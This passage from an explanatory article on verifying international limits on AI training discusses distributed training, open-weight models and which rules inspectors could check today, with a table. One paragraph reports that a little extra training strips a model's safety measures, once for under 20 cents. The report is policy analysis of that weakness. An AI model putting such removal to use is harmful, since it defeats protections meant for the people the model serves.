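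Developers can also split one training run across several sites. Ansari cites start-ups that have trained models across continents over ordinary internet connections. These models have up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than frontier models, and it is unclear whether the method can scale to match them. Even so, inspectors would need to count all the chips a developer controls, wherever they are.

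A rule on training runs could do little to control openly released models. Gomes reports that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and people can run many of them on their own computers. A little extra training can remove a model's safety measures, and no limit on computing power could be low enough to catch it. In one experiment, removing them from a commercial model that its developer let customers adapt cost less than 20 cents.

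Gomes argues that restricting open models would push users towards less visible suppliers, and prefers safety checks built into the hardware. These checks might work in data centres, but they would do little about the home computers that people already own. The sample rule could help with the largest open models, because developers would at least have to declare their tests before training, but inspectors could not guard a model once it was released.

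### Which rules inspectors could check today

| Rule | Could inspectors check it now? |
|---|---|
| A declared data centre contains the chips its owner listed | Yes, by counting them and installing cameras |
| A particular data centre stays switched off | Yes, with visits and power meters |
| Nobody has a secret site with more than 100,000 chips | Mostly, with satellites, sales records and intelligence |
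| Nobody starts a run above 10²⁶ operations without declared tests | Partly, with very open access and help from staff |
| Nobody carries out a run above 10²⁴ operations | No |
| Nobody has a model with a particular dangerous ability | No |

The sample rule is in the middle of the table because inspectors can find most of the places where a run of 10²⁶ operations could happen, but can't yet reliably tell what the chips there are doing. To adopt such a rule now, governments would have to accept a fair amount of uncertainty or show inspectors far more than they have been willing to so far.

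An easier rule would require each government to declare every data centre with more than 10,000 advanced chips and let inspectors count them. This would reveal much less than access to models or code. An enemy could still use the list to choose targets, and Iran's experience will not have eased that concern. But Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Inspectors need to know where the chips are before they can enforce a limit on training runs, although counting chips would not by itself make any model safer.
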